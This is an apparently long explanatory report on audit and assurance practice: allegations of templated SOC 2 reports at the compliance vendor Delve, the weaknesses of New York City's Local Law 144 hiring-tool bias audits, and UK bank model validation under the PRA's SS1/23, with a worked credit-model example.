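Dozens of vendors sell software that prepares companies for a SOC 2 examination. The software can save time and improve the evidence, because an accountant who connects directly to a client's systems no longer depends on screenshots the client picked. Most of these vendors are not accounting firms, so they cannot sign a report. Some refer clients to a network of accounting firms, which are often small and sometimes have operations overseas.

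The profession was worried about this arrangement before anyone publicly accused Delve. In Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, published in February 2026, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman said that any five reports from such a network would be the same except for the client's logo. Schellman competes with these networks, so O'Brien has a reason to criticize them. But the AICPA has since told its own inspectors to make much the same comparison.

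A vendor that supplies much of an accountant's business can put pressure on the accountant, which adds to the usual problem that the audited company pays for the audit. In April 2026, Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* advised accountants to scrutinize contracts with these vendors, particularly terms that give the vendor control over the accountant's judgement or access to evidence. The accounting firm Plante Moran says in *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) that the auditor must remain independent in deciding the scope, timing, evidence and conclusions.

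### The leaked drafts

Two former MIT students founded Delve in 2023. It raised $32 million in July 2025 and advertised an "AI-native" platform that would get companies through compliance in days. On 18 March 2026, the pseudonymous DeepDelver (2026) published *Delve*, which accused the company of faking the results. DeepDelver claims to work for a former client and to have compared notes with people at other clients.

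The main evidence is a leaked Google spreadsheet with links to clients' audit reports. In late December 2025, several hundred clients received an email warning them that the spreadsheet was open to the public. In a letter to clients soon afterwards, which DeepDelver reproduces, Delve's chief executive blamed human error, confirmed that the spreadsheet contained customer information and links to draft audit reports, and called the accusations false. Since Delve accepts that the spreadsheet existed, the dispute is about what the drafts prove.

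DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 drafts, 259 of them Type II. A sentence about security software that scans devices automatically appeared in 493 drafts, and an ungrammatical sentence about security policies appeared in 492. The scanning sentence comes from the system description, which is the client's part of the report. Companies that use the same software can be expected to share some wording there, but the match suggests that nearly all of them adopted a stock description of their own security, though it does not mean that the 493 reports were identical.

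According to DeepDelver, the accountant's part of all 259 Type II drafts listed the same tests with the same results. In each draft, four controls "could not be tested" because nothing had happened to trigger them. For three of these controls, the drafts reported that no client had suffered a security incident, made a significant change to its key staff or lost a customer. The fourth was cyber insurance, which the drafts described as untestable because there had been no cyber incidents, although an accountant can check insurance by asking to see the policy.

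Many small companies go three months without a known security incident, but fewer go that long without losing a customer. If each client had a 95% chance of keeping every customer for the period, the chance that all 259 did so would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or about 1 in 590,000. At 99%, it would be about 7%. The true number of clients is probably lower, because the spreadsheet contained test entries and repeated attempts for the same company. Some young companies may also have had hardly any customers to lose. Even so, stock text is a much more likely explanation than 259 separate findings.

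Some drafts already contained the auditor's opinion and test results although the client had not yet filled in its name, description or network diagram. In one row of the spreadsheet, somebody had entered "g" as the company's name, and the draft included an independent auditor's report on "g". The drafts also included the licence number of Accorp, the accounting firm that DeepDelver says handled most of the SOC 2 work. One had a different firm's name on its cover but Accorp's number under the opinion.

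This is good evidence that a program inserted clients' names into a template that already contained a favourable opinion. It does not show whether the accountants then carried out the tests and corrected the draft wherever the results differed. DeepDelver answers that the final reports match the drafts. DeepDelver cites two clients whose final reports reportedly differed from the drafts only in the accountant's digital signature, and asserts that the same is true of the rest.

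An accountant could still, in principle, have run every test and found each prepared answer correct. The accountants' working papers would settle whether that happened, because they should show which records someone examined and when. A leak from Delve would not normally include those papers.

### Ready-made minutes and trust pages

DeepDelver bases other accusations on experience as a client, supported by screenshots. Delve's platform allegedly offered ready-made board meeting minutes, three prepared security "incidents" and ten standard risks, which clients could accept with a click. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve marked training, background checks and device security as complete for employees who had done none of them.

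A template for board minutes is an ordinary office document, but minutes of a meeting that never took place are false evidence. Which of these a client ended up with depended on how much Delve had filled in and whether the client's board actually met. DeepDelver admits that their company accepted the minutes and also adopted security policies it knew to be inaccurate, because rewriting them would have taken too long. This admission makes the account more credible, since it reflects badly on DeepDelver's own company. If the account is true, Delve is not the only one to blame, because a client's management signs the assertion that its description is accurate.

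The "trust pages" were public web pages on which clients listed their security measures. DeepDelver says the company could publish its page, with a complete list, when it first logged in, and that the page helped it win sales. The list included data-recovery exercises and a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break into a system. The company had done neither, and more than half of the listed measures were never in place. Later, some large customers asked to see the penetration test report, and the company lost several deals. A page like this is an advertising claim and needs substantiation, as Workado's accuracy figure did.

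### Delve's reply

Delve published its first answer, *Response to Misleading Claims*, on 20 March 2026. It said that customers could bring their own auditor or choose one from its network of independent, accredited firms. It said overlap between reports was normal because most compliance platforms let clients adopt a fixed set of controls based on published standards. It also said that the templates came from the auditors and that it did not dictate the final reports. In a later statement, Delve said that it does not fake evidence or sign audit reports, and that licensed firms collect the evidence and issue the opinions.

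Much of Delve's account is compatible with the leak. DeepDelver agrees that accounting firms signed the reports, so the two disagree only about who did the examining. If Accorp had written the template, its licence number could be expected to appear there. Delve is also right that companies can legitimately share a list of controls, since two companies can both promise to close old accounts within a day. But a shared list of controls does not explain shared results, and who wrote the template matters little if nobody did the tests.

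Delve's founders went further in April. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, quotes them as blaming "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower". They accused DeepDelver of mixing fabricated claims with screenshots taken out of context. Delve answered the charge that its product contained almost no AI by pointing out that DeepDelver had admitted that Delve's AI answered 70% of a security questionnaire, and that the article had picked out one manual integration and ignored more than 600 automated tests. The 70% figure does not address DeepDelver's complaint about the questionnaire, which was that the AI drew on inaccurate policies and so gave customers false answers.

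The accounting firms have said much less in public. DeepDelver alleges that over 99% of Delve's recent clients went to Accorp or to Gradient, which certifies companies against the security standard ISO 27001, and that both operate from India behind American postal addresses. An audit run from overseas can still have value, provided the firm holds the required licence. Accorp has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the blog Development Corporate. Scape, a Delve customer, named Accorp as its auditor in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* and described the firm as peer-reviewed under the AICPA's scheme. Accorp's denial and Scape's account may both be true, because a firm can audit a vendor's customers without any formal tie to the vendor. Scape defended its own security but ordered a new review from a second auditor.

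### What followed

In *The Delve Scandal*, an article for the business magazine *Inc.*, Sherry reported that technology companies began to distance themselves from Delve within days. In early April Delve confirmed that it had parted ways with Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it in 2024, and Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. An investor can drop a company for many reasons, so the split does not establish whether the accusations about the audits are true.

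Delve's own concessions carry more weight. Its chief executive admitted that it "grew too fast and fell short" of its standards, according to a summary of TechCrunch's reporting by Observatorio Global, and it removed accounting firms it considered substandard from its network. Two weeks earlier, it had described the firms in that network as established and widely used. It also offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, promised to label its templates more clearly, and moved its correspondence with auditors into channels that customers could read. These concessions suggest that Delve had found fault with some of the auditors it recommended, but they are not an admission of fabrication.

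Delve also became a defendant in a lawsuit over a data breach at Mercor, which uses gig workers to train AI systems. ComplianceHub lists five suits over the breach, which came through a compromise of the AI software LiteLLM. According to a Business Insider report carried by corrmag, one of them also names BerriAI, which makes LiteLLM, and Delve, which had certified BerriAI's compliance with certain standards. The complaint cites a "whistleblower" who exposed misconduct at Delve, so it appears to repeat the accusations rather than add evidence for them. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if Delve's reports are flawed, the liability may fall on the companies that relied on them.

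The accusations were still unproven on 21 May 2026, when Chio (2026) discussed them as allegations in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*. Chio runs a company that sells software in the same field.

The accounting profession acted on the general problem without naming Delve. American accounting firms that do this work undergo peer review, in which other accountants inspect a selection of their files. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes the instructions that reviewers received in May. A single SOC 2 file is often not enough, because a report copied from a template can look sound on its own. If there are warning signs, such as deadlines that seem unreasonably short, the reviewer may pull several files, often about five, from different partners and compare them. When the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are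 identical across the files, the work does not meet professional standards. The firm may then have to change its quality controls or pay for an outside check of finished reports.

The AICPA also planned to contact reviewers early in the process from 1 June. But peer review covers only firms that have enrolled in it. Pawlicki says that accountants who sign fraudulent reports outside the scheme, and people who sign without a licence, are breaking state law. State authorities are responsible for dealing with them.

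### Signs of an empty report

A buyer cannot see the accountant's working papers, but a genuine examination leaves evidence in the report. The system description should name the supplier's actual product, explain how data move through it and describe risks specific to its kind of business. It should also agree with the tests. DeepDelver found one client that had replaced the stock description with its own detailed one and claimed to have passed all five criteria, although the tests in the same report covered only security.

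AAFCPAs' *SOC Reports* (2026) treats a report with no faults as a reason for concern, though readers tend to take it as good news, because most organisations have some exceptions, meaning cases where a control did not work as described. A report that lists two late account closures and the supplier's explanation of them is better evidence that someone checked the controls than a page of "no exceptions noted". Untested controls deserve attention too. If the accountant could not test a control because no customer left during the quarter, the buyer can ask the supplier whether that is true.

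The report should describe each test in enough detail for another accountant to repeat it. "Inspected the policy" is too vague. It is more useful to write that the accountant selected 25 of the 140 employees who left between January and June and compared each one's last day with the system's record of when their account closed. Readers can then judge how much the test proves. For example, even if all 25 accounts had closed on time, as many as one in ten of the 140 might have closed late.

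A licensed accounting firm should sign the report, and the buyer should be able to find the firm in a state register and see its peer review results. A buyer can also ask how many people the firm employs and how many SOC 2 reports it signs in a year. The price is another clue. DeepDelver's company says it paid $6,000 for a package of SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, which would be only $30 an hour for the testing even if the rest of the package were free.

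An accountant with a real licence can still sign a report without doing the work, so checking the licence is not enough. Comparing reports from the same accounting firm is a harder check to cheat, and large buyers can do it themselves. A bank or hospital group with hundreds of software suppliers probably has several such reports on file and can compare them, as the AICPA's reviewers do. Similar lists of controls are not a concern, but if the samples and results are also the same, the buyer should ask the firm what it tested at each supplier.

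## A mandatory audit with narrow criteria: New York City's hiring law

Companies usually get a SOC 2 report because their customers ask for one. New York City's Local Law 144, by contrast, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an outside auditor check the tools for bias every year, and to publish the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. It was the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, as Wright and colleagues noted in *Null Compliance* (2024). But the law requires auditors to check so little that a biased tool can still appear fair after an audit.

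### Who has to do what

The law covers tools that help employers screen people for jobs or promotion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, set out the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A covered tool produces a score, tag, ranking or recommendation, using a technique in which a computer at least partly identifies the inputs and their weights. The tool is covered only if the employer relies on that output alone, weights it more than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

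The law can cover a tool that doesn't make the final decision, such as a program that picks CVs for interview, but it doesn't cover software that only transcribes interviews. It also exempts calculators, spreadsheets and junk email filters, according to *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023).

An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The employer must post a summary on the jobs section of its website, with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. This notice must explain how to request another selection process if one is available, but the employer does not have to offer one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s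 AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes this as a right to "opt out", which overstates the rule. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The rule defines an independent auditor as a person or group capable of objective and impartial judgement on everything within the audit's scope. It disqualifies anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. It also disqualifies anyone who, at any point during the audit, works for the vendor or for an employer that uses or wants to use the tool, or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The employer or the vendor can choose the auditor, who needs no licence, registration or training. The rule does not clearly exclude someone who advised the employer on its hiring data last year, although an accountant would recognise a self-review threat.

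### The impact ratio

Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply for a job, and the tool sends 40 women and 60 men to interview. The selection rates are 20% and 30%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate, so the women's ratio is 20/30, or 0.67, and the men's is 1. The auditor makes the same calculation for seven categories of race and ethnicity, and for each combination of sex and race or ethnicity.

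US federal agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 has no such threshold. An employer complies by publishing its tool's ratio, whether that is 0.67 or 0.2. In one of the city's worked examples, an imaginary tool scores applicants for "culture fit" and Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. Local Law 144 would not stop an employer from using this tool.

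The law does not require the auditor to give an overall opinion, so the audit report is closer to an agreed-upon procedures report than to assurance. The law also sets no pass mark, so an auditor who says a tool "passed" is using one the auditor chose.

### What the ratio leaves out

A tool that chose candidates at random would have impact ratios close to 1 in any large group of applicants, and it would be useless for hiring. The required calculations do not measure whether the people a tool selects would do the job better than those it rejects.

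The audit criteria also leave out age and disability. A program that rejected everyone over 50 could still select men and women, and people of every race, at equal rates. Wright and colleagues note that the federal employment regulator's first settlement in an algorithmic hiring case, in 2023, concerned a system that automatically screened out older applicants. An auditor following the city's minimum requirements would not have checked for age discrimination.

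Small samples are another weakness. With 200 applicants of each sex, the 95% confidence interval around the ratio of 0.67 runs from about 0.47 to 0.94. If only 20 women and 20 men applied, and four women and six men got through, the ratio would still be 0.67, but the interval would run from about 0.2 to 2, so the tool might even favour women. The rule does not require auditors to report this uncertainty. They may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided they explain why and still publish the group's numbers. This is statistically reasonable, but it leaves some applicants not knowing whether the tool disadvantages their group. In the reports that Wright and colleagues examined, auditors omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

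For tools that score applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. But employers set their own cut-offs, as *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out. Suppose that 98 of 200 women and 102 of 200 men score above the median, and the employer interviews only the top 40 applicants, 12 of whom are women. The employer would publish the ratio based on the median, 0.96, although the ratio of interview rates is 0.43.

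### Audits built on other employers' data

An employer may rely on an audit that uses other employers' data in two situations: if it has never used the tool, or if it has given the auditor data from its own use. The provision helps small employers, which may have too few applicants for a meaningful calculation. But the rule sets no minimum share for the employer's own data, so a large pool can hide what happens at one company:

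| Source of data | Women selected | Men selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer | 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Other employers | 1,470 of 4,900 | 1,470 of 4,900 | 1.00 |
| All together | 1,480 of 5,000 | 1,490 of 5,000 | 0.99 |

This employer's tool selects men at twice the rate of women, yet the employer can publish a ratio of 0.99. Like Workado's 98%, the ratio is correct, but for somebody else's data. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data in a posted audit came from the employer that posted it.

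If there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, and the summary must explain where it came from. About 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used test data. In at least one case, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores tend to be similar across groups, regardless of how the real tool scores them.

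### What employers have published

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which has argued for more demanding audits, but the team published its data and code so that others could check them.

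In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues, who analysed 13 different reports from 2023, found that only nine of 386 ratios (2.3%) were below 0.8. These results are closer than they look, because a full audit contains 23 ratios. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, about 42% of audits would contain at least one below that level.

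Auditors did not apply the formula consistently. The city's definition divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, so a ratio cannot exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

Missing data cause more trouble. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their sex or race. Suppose a tool selected 54 of 200 women and 60 of 200 men, for a ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 54/250 and the ratio would drop to 0.72. If all 50 were women whom it selected, the ratio would rise to 1.39. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published audits and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed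 instead that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of sexes and races as the rest, the share fell to 28%.

Vendors and auditors still drew broad conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that "any biases" did not influence its screening features, although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where the data lacked the sex or race of the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published report in which that auditor had failed a tool. A typical audit can show that, among applicants who disclosed their sex and race, a tool selected some groups at similar rates over a certain period. The claim that a tool is "free from bias" is much broader and would need evidence about age, disability and the employer's actual cut-off, among other things.

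### Why silence proves nothing

Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices in October and November 2023 to see what a job seeker could find. The search covered 391 employers, mostly ones that hire Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its profiles on two job sites. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, and 11 employers had published both. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers email to applicants.

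Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covered, so the 5% that published audits is not a compliance rate. If the law covered only those 18 employers, the compliance rate was 100%. If it covered 300, the rate was only 6%. An employer with nothing on its website may use no automated tool, may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor or may have an unfavourable audit that it has not published. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". The lack of a report is not evidence of a violation, because an outsider cannot tell whether the employer had to publish one.

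The cause is the law's definition of a covered tool. An employer that lets a CV-ranking program decide whom to interview is covered, but one that treats the same program's ranking as one of several equally weighted factors is not. Only the employer knows how much weight the ranking gets, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge the employer's conclusion about whether the law applies. When the researchers followed up by email, 26 employers replied, and 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One company said that it used such tools elsewhere but had avoided using them for jobs in New York City.

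Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. The largest fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 could be used against the employer in one. Several auditors told the researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Another employer took down a report that contained ratios below 0.8, though it did not explain why. The published audits are therefore probably more favourable than the unpublished ones.

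### Working as an auditor under the law

Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023. Most of the auditors liked the law's intentions but thought it ineffective. Their main practical problem was getting data. The law makes employers responsible for the audit, but vendors often hold the records and resisted sharing them because of trade secrets or sensitive personal data. One auditor described having to be "aggressive with the vendor".

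Auditors also had a lot of freedom over which data to use. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that an audit can leave out particular periods as long as the published results disclose this. One auditor Groves and colleagues interviewed said somebody acting in bad faith could easily pick records that gave "stellar results". Others described guessing applicants' race or sex from their names, which the researchers say the city prohibits. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female.

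The interviewees disagreed about who could call themselves an auditor. Some sold advice along with the audit, while others thought advice and auditing should not mix and refused the title for that reason. Early on, some companies had another department do the audit, on the theory that it was independent. The city's rule appears to forbid this, since the department's staff work for the employer. But employers do not have to send their audits to the city, so to catch a violation, someone would have to find the report and ask who wrote it.

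### How the city enforced it

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that found the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's public hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

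The agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The agency had therefore checked companies that had at least tried to comply, so its review could not show how many others should have published an audit.

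The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. This reasoning is close to circular, because applicants who do not know that a tool has scored them will not know to complain, and the lack of a published audit does not show whether an employer has complied. Wright and colleagues had thought that the law gave the agency no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that it could do so and rarely did. The agency agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The agreed changes include better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools. The agency declined to study why there were so few complaints or to set up a way of finding violations without them.

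The agency has since gained a more aggressive leader and more money. Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the FTC, became commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has more staff, a new research and analytics division, and algorithmic decision-making among its priorities, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October. This makes investigations under Local Law 144 more likely, though Levine's early work has also covered pricing, subscriptions and worker protections, which will compete for the same staff.

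### The case for a modest first law

An auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues compared the law to a first pancake, which is always bad but has to come before the better ones. The comparison has some merit. Before 2023, hardly anyone outside a company could see how its hiring software treated different groups, and no law requires employers to publish the same figures for human recruiters. The calculations are simple, and pooled data spare small employers the expense of a separate study. Some interviewees said the audits had made clients document their systems and discuss AI more openly with their staff. Researchers could criticise the audits in such detail only because employers had to publish them.

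Few audits are easy to find publicly, however. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. They found no city-run public archive, and some employers or auditors had replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

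Job seekers, whom the law was supposed to help, have gained the least. The Cornell students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without finding one. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough for an applicant to decide whether to apply. Even with a clear report, most people would have to accept the tool or give up on the job.

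A low-cost law could still have produced better evidence. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the regulator before they use a covered tool, and that the regulator keep all the audits in one public place. That would make reports easier to find and harder to replace unnoticed, but an employer could still decide that it was exempt and register nothing. The city could close that gap by requiring every employer that uses software to rank or screen applicants to file a short statement, signed by a named manager, of whether the law applies and why. An employer that used such software and filed nothing would then be breaking the law, however little weight it gave the results.

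## Internal assurance with a named senior manager: model validation in banks

New York's hiring law relies on outside auditors, who often struggle to get data. Banks have their own employees check their models, and those employees can usually see the data, tests and results. In the United Kingdom, a named senior manager must also answer for whether the checking works. Banks have long used statistical models to decide whom to lend to and how much capital to hold against losses, and they now check much of their AI the same way.

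The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, sets out how it expects banks to manage model risk in SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023). The principles took effect on 17 May 2024. SS1/23 defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn inputs into outputs, which need not be numbers.

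SS1/23 applies to banks, building societies and certain large investment firms that have permission to calculate their required capital with their own models. It does not apply to insurers, credit unions, British branches of foreign banks or smaller lenders without that permission. A bank can get the permission before it meets SS1/23, as the PRA clarified in its *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (April 2026), but it then has 12 months to comply.

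### The three lines

Banks usually divide responsibility for risk into three "lines". The first is the business team, which includes the developers who build and test a model, the users who base decisions on it, and the owner, who is accountable for its development and performance. The second is the risk department, which writes the policy on models and usually validates them. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs.

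Validators give an opinion on whether a model is sound for a particular use. They must not take part in building the model or have a stake in its approval. According to *Model risk management*, by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, validators can work in the first or second line of defence or for an outside firm, as long as they are independent of the people who develop, own and use the model.

Internal auditors, who report to the board, check whether the validators have enough expertise and authority, whether their work suits the risk, and whether model owners follow the bank's policy. They do not normally repeat the validators' statistical analysis. If a validator approved a model after reading only the developer's summary, the auditors should notice that the file contains no independent tests. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, also requires internal audits.

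### Validating a vendor's credit model

Suppose a British bank covered by SS1/23 wants to buy a machine-learning model that predicts whether an applicant for a personal loan will default within a year. It plans to use the predictions to decide which applicants to accept and what interest rates to charge them.

The bank first enters the model in its inventory, a register of every model in use, under development or retired. The entry records the model's purpose, its actual use, its limitations, the range of data on which it should work, and the names of the validators. The bank then assigns a risk tier based on the model's materiality, such as how many customers it affects, and its complexity. This model ranks high on both. The tier determines how thorough the validation must be and how often the bank must monitor the model. An owner who wants to finish quickly therefore has a reason to propose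 a low tier, so the validators reassess the tier independently.

Next, the validators review the model's purpose and data. If the vendor built the model with data on homeowners and the bank lends mainly to young renters, good results on the vendor's customers may not hold for the bank's. Workado made a similar mistake when it took a result obtained on research abstracts and advertised it to people who wrote marketing copy. The bank must check that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant to its own customers, and assess the effect of any mismatch.

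The validators then test the method. They examine the theory and the choice of inputs, change one input at a time to see how the prediction responds, and compare the model with an alternative, called a challenger, such as a simple statistical formula with ten inputs. If the formula predicts defaults almost as well as the model, the bank may be better off using it because its staff can understand it.

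Machine-learning models are harder to explain. Validators often use tools such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributes to a prediction. In slides for the PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), supervisors warned that these tools assume the inputs are unrelated, which is rarely true of real data. Income and rent, for example, tend to rise together. In a test where the researchers knew the true order of importance, one result ranked the 35th most important input second. A plausible chart of which inputs matter most is therefore weak evidence of how a model works.

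The validators also compare predictions with outcomes. They run the vendor's model on 10,000 of the bank's past loans, using only what the bank knew when it made them, and count the defaults in the following year:

| Predicted risk | Loans | Predicted default rate | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5,000 | 1% | 50 | 54 |
| Medium | 3,000 | 3% | 90 | 99 |
| High | 2,000 | 8% | 160 | 214 |

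The model puts the three groups in the right order, so it could help the bank decide whom to refuse. It is less suitable for setting interest rates, because 10.7% of the high-risk borrowers defaulted rather than the predicted 8%. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation of the number of high-risk defaults would be √(2,000 × 0.08 × 0.92), or about 12, so the 54 extra defaults are very unlikely to be due to chance. A recession can make many borrowers default together, so the validators should also test other years. If the bank loses 70% of the balance on each default, it would underestimate its losses in this group by about £1.90 for every £100 lent.

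The test includes only people whom the bank accepted under its old rules, so it cannot show how well the model predicts defaults among those the bank used to refuse. Adding more loans of the same kind would not fix this. The validators may want to limit the model's use to applicants like those in the test.

They then make a recommendation to whoever has authority to approve models, usually a committee. The committee could reject the model, or approve it for deciding which applicants to accept but not for pricing high-risk loans. It could also allow pricing with a correction that multiplies the high-risk predictions by 214/160 (about 1.34). The bank has to justify such a correction, have someone independent review it and decide in advance when to remove it. If the lending department uses the model without approval, the bank must treat this as a temporary exception and report it to senior management.

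After approval, the bank monitors the model against thresholds it has already set. Since defaults can take a year to appear, it should also watch for earlier signs, such as missed first payments or a change in the mix of applicants. The validators periodically repeat a lighter version of their work, and the bank tests the model again after any material change. Several small updates can add up to a material change, so the bank needs to track those too.

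SS1/23 makes people accountable for these tasks without prescribing a signature for each. The bank could arrange the signatures like this:

| Stage | What the vendor hands over | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory and tier | Version number, intended uses and known limitations | Model owner, then the lead validator to confirm the tier |
| Purpose and data | Sources, dates and make-up of the development data, with any adjustments | Lead validator |
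| Method | Inputs, technique and assumptions, with access for the bank's own tests | Lead validator |
| Outcomes | The vendor's test results and a fixed version to run on past loans | Lead validator |
| Limits and approval | Conditions in which the model may be unreliable | Committee chair for the decision, head of lending to accept the limits |
| Monitoring | Prompt notice of faults | Model owner, then a validator who reviews the reports |
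| Change | Advance notice of each update, with old and new versions to compare | Lead validator and committee chair, if the change is material |

If a vendor refuses to share its code, the bank can still validate its own use of the model, provided that the documentation is detailed enough and the bank can run its own tests. The bank must also make sure that somebody has validated the model to the bank's own standards, and marketing material is not enough to show this. The board and senior management remain responsible for the risk of a model the bank has bought.

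Getting this material can be slow. At three roundtables that the Bank of England held with banks and insurers in late 2025, participants complained that AI suppliers varied in how well they knew regulated firms' requirements, which delayed contracts (Bank of England, 2026). Several suggested that the Bank bring AI suppliers and financial firms together to agree minimum standards.

### What naming a senior manager adds

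The owner, the validators and the committee each answer for their part. Under SS1/23, the most senior person responsible for the risks from the bank's models, often the chief risk officer, must make sure that the whole arrangement works. That person's duties include ensuring that validation is independent, giving it enough staff and systems, and acting promptly when the bank's model risk exceeds its board's limit.

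The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to British banks since 2016, gives this appointment legal weight. Regulators must approve the people who hold the most senior positions, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. The manager's statement must explicitly name model risk, which makes it hard to argue later that someone else was responsible for it.

If a bank breaks a regulatory requirement in a manager's area, the regulator can also take action against the manager. It must prove that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Penalties include fines, public censure and a ban from senior roles. SS1/23 contains expectations rather than rules, so a poor validation does not automatically break a requirement, but it could count against a manager who claims to have acted reasonably.

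In 2023, the PRA fined a former chief information officer of TSB Bank £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to manage the bank's outsourcing before a disastrous IT migration in 2018. The case involved a supplier whose readiness the bank had not checked well enough. Although no model was involved, a manager responsible for a vendor's credit model could face a similar accusation.

Naming a senior manager as responsible for a model gives that person a reason to ask for evidence and keep it. Dated validation reports, requests for more staff and decisions to restrict a model can help show that the manager took reasonable steps. Naming a manager does not itself improve the model's predictions, and the same incentive can also produce paperwork whose main purpose is to protect the manager. One reason suggested at the Bank of England's roundtables for risk departments' caution about AI was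 that they wanted to demonstrate compliance comprehensively.

Responsibility for an AI system as a whole is less clear. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that many people may be involved in approving and running one. The PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat their customers, told a parliamentary inquiry that firms did not need a new senior manager for AI. Addleshaw Goddard expects the focus in many firms to be on the chief operations officer, who normally oversees technology. A bank could therefore have one manager responsible for validating the credit model and another for the system that runs it. Unless their statements of responsibilities make clear who deals with a fault, each manager may expect the other to do so.

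The regulators do not plan to redesign the regime for AI. The Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA launched in January 2026, left the regime unchanged. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* expects clarification of how the regime applies to autonomous AI. In October, the Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) announced proposals to significantly reduce the number of roles that need enhanced checks.

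Some officials consider overall accountability more important than having a person approve each AI decision. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports this view from executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. One practical reason for it is that an employee who has to approve 400 loan decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is rarely enough to find a mistake in the model. A senior manager, however, can restrict the model or pay for better tests.

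### The American guidance and generative AI

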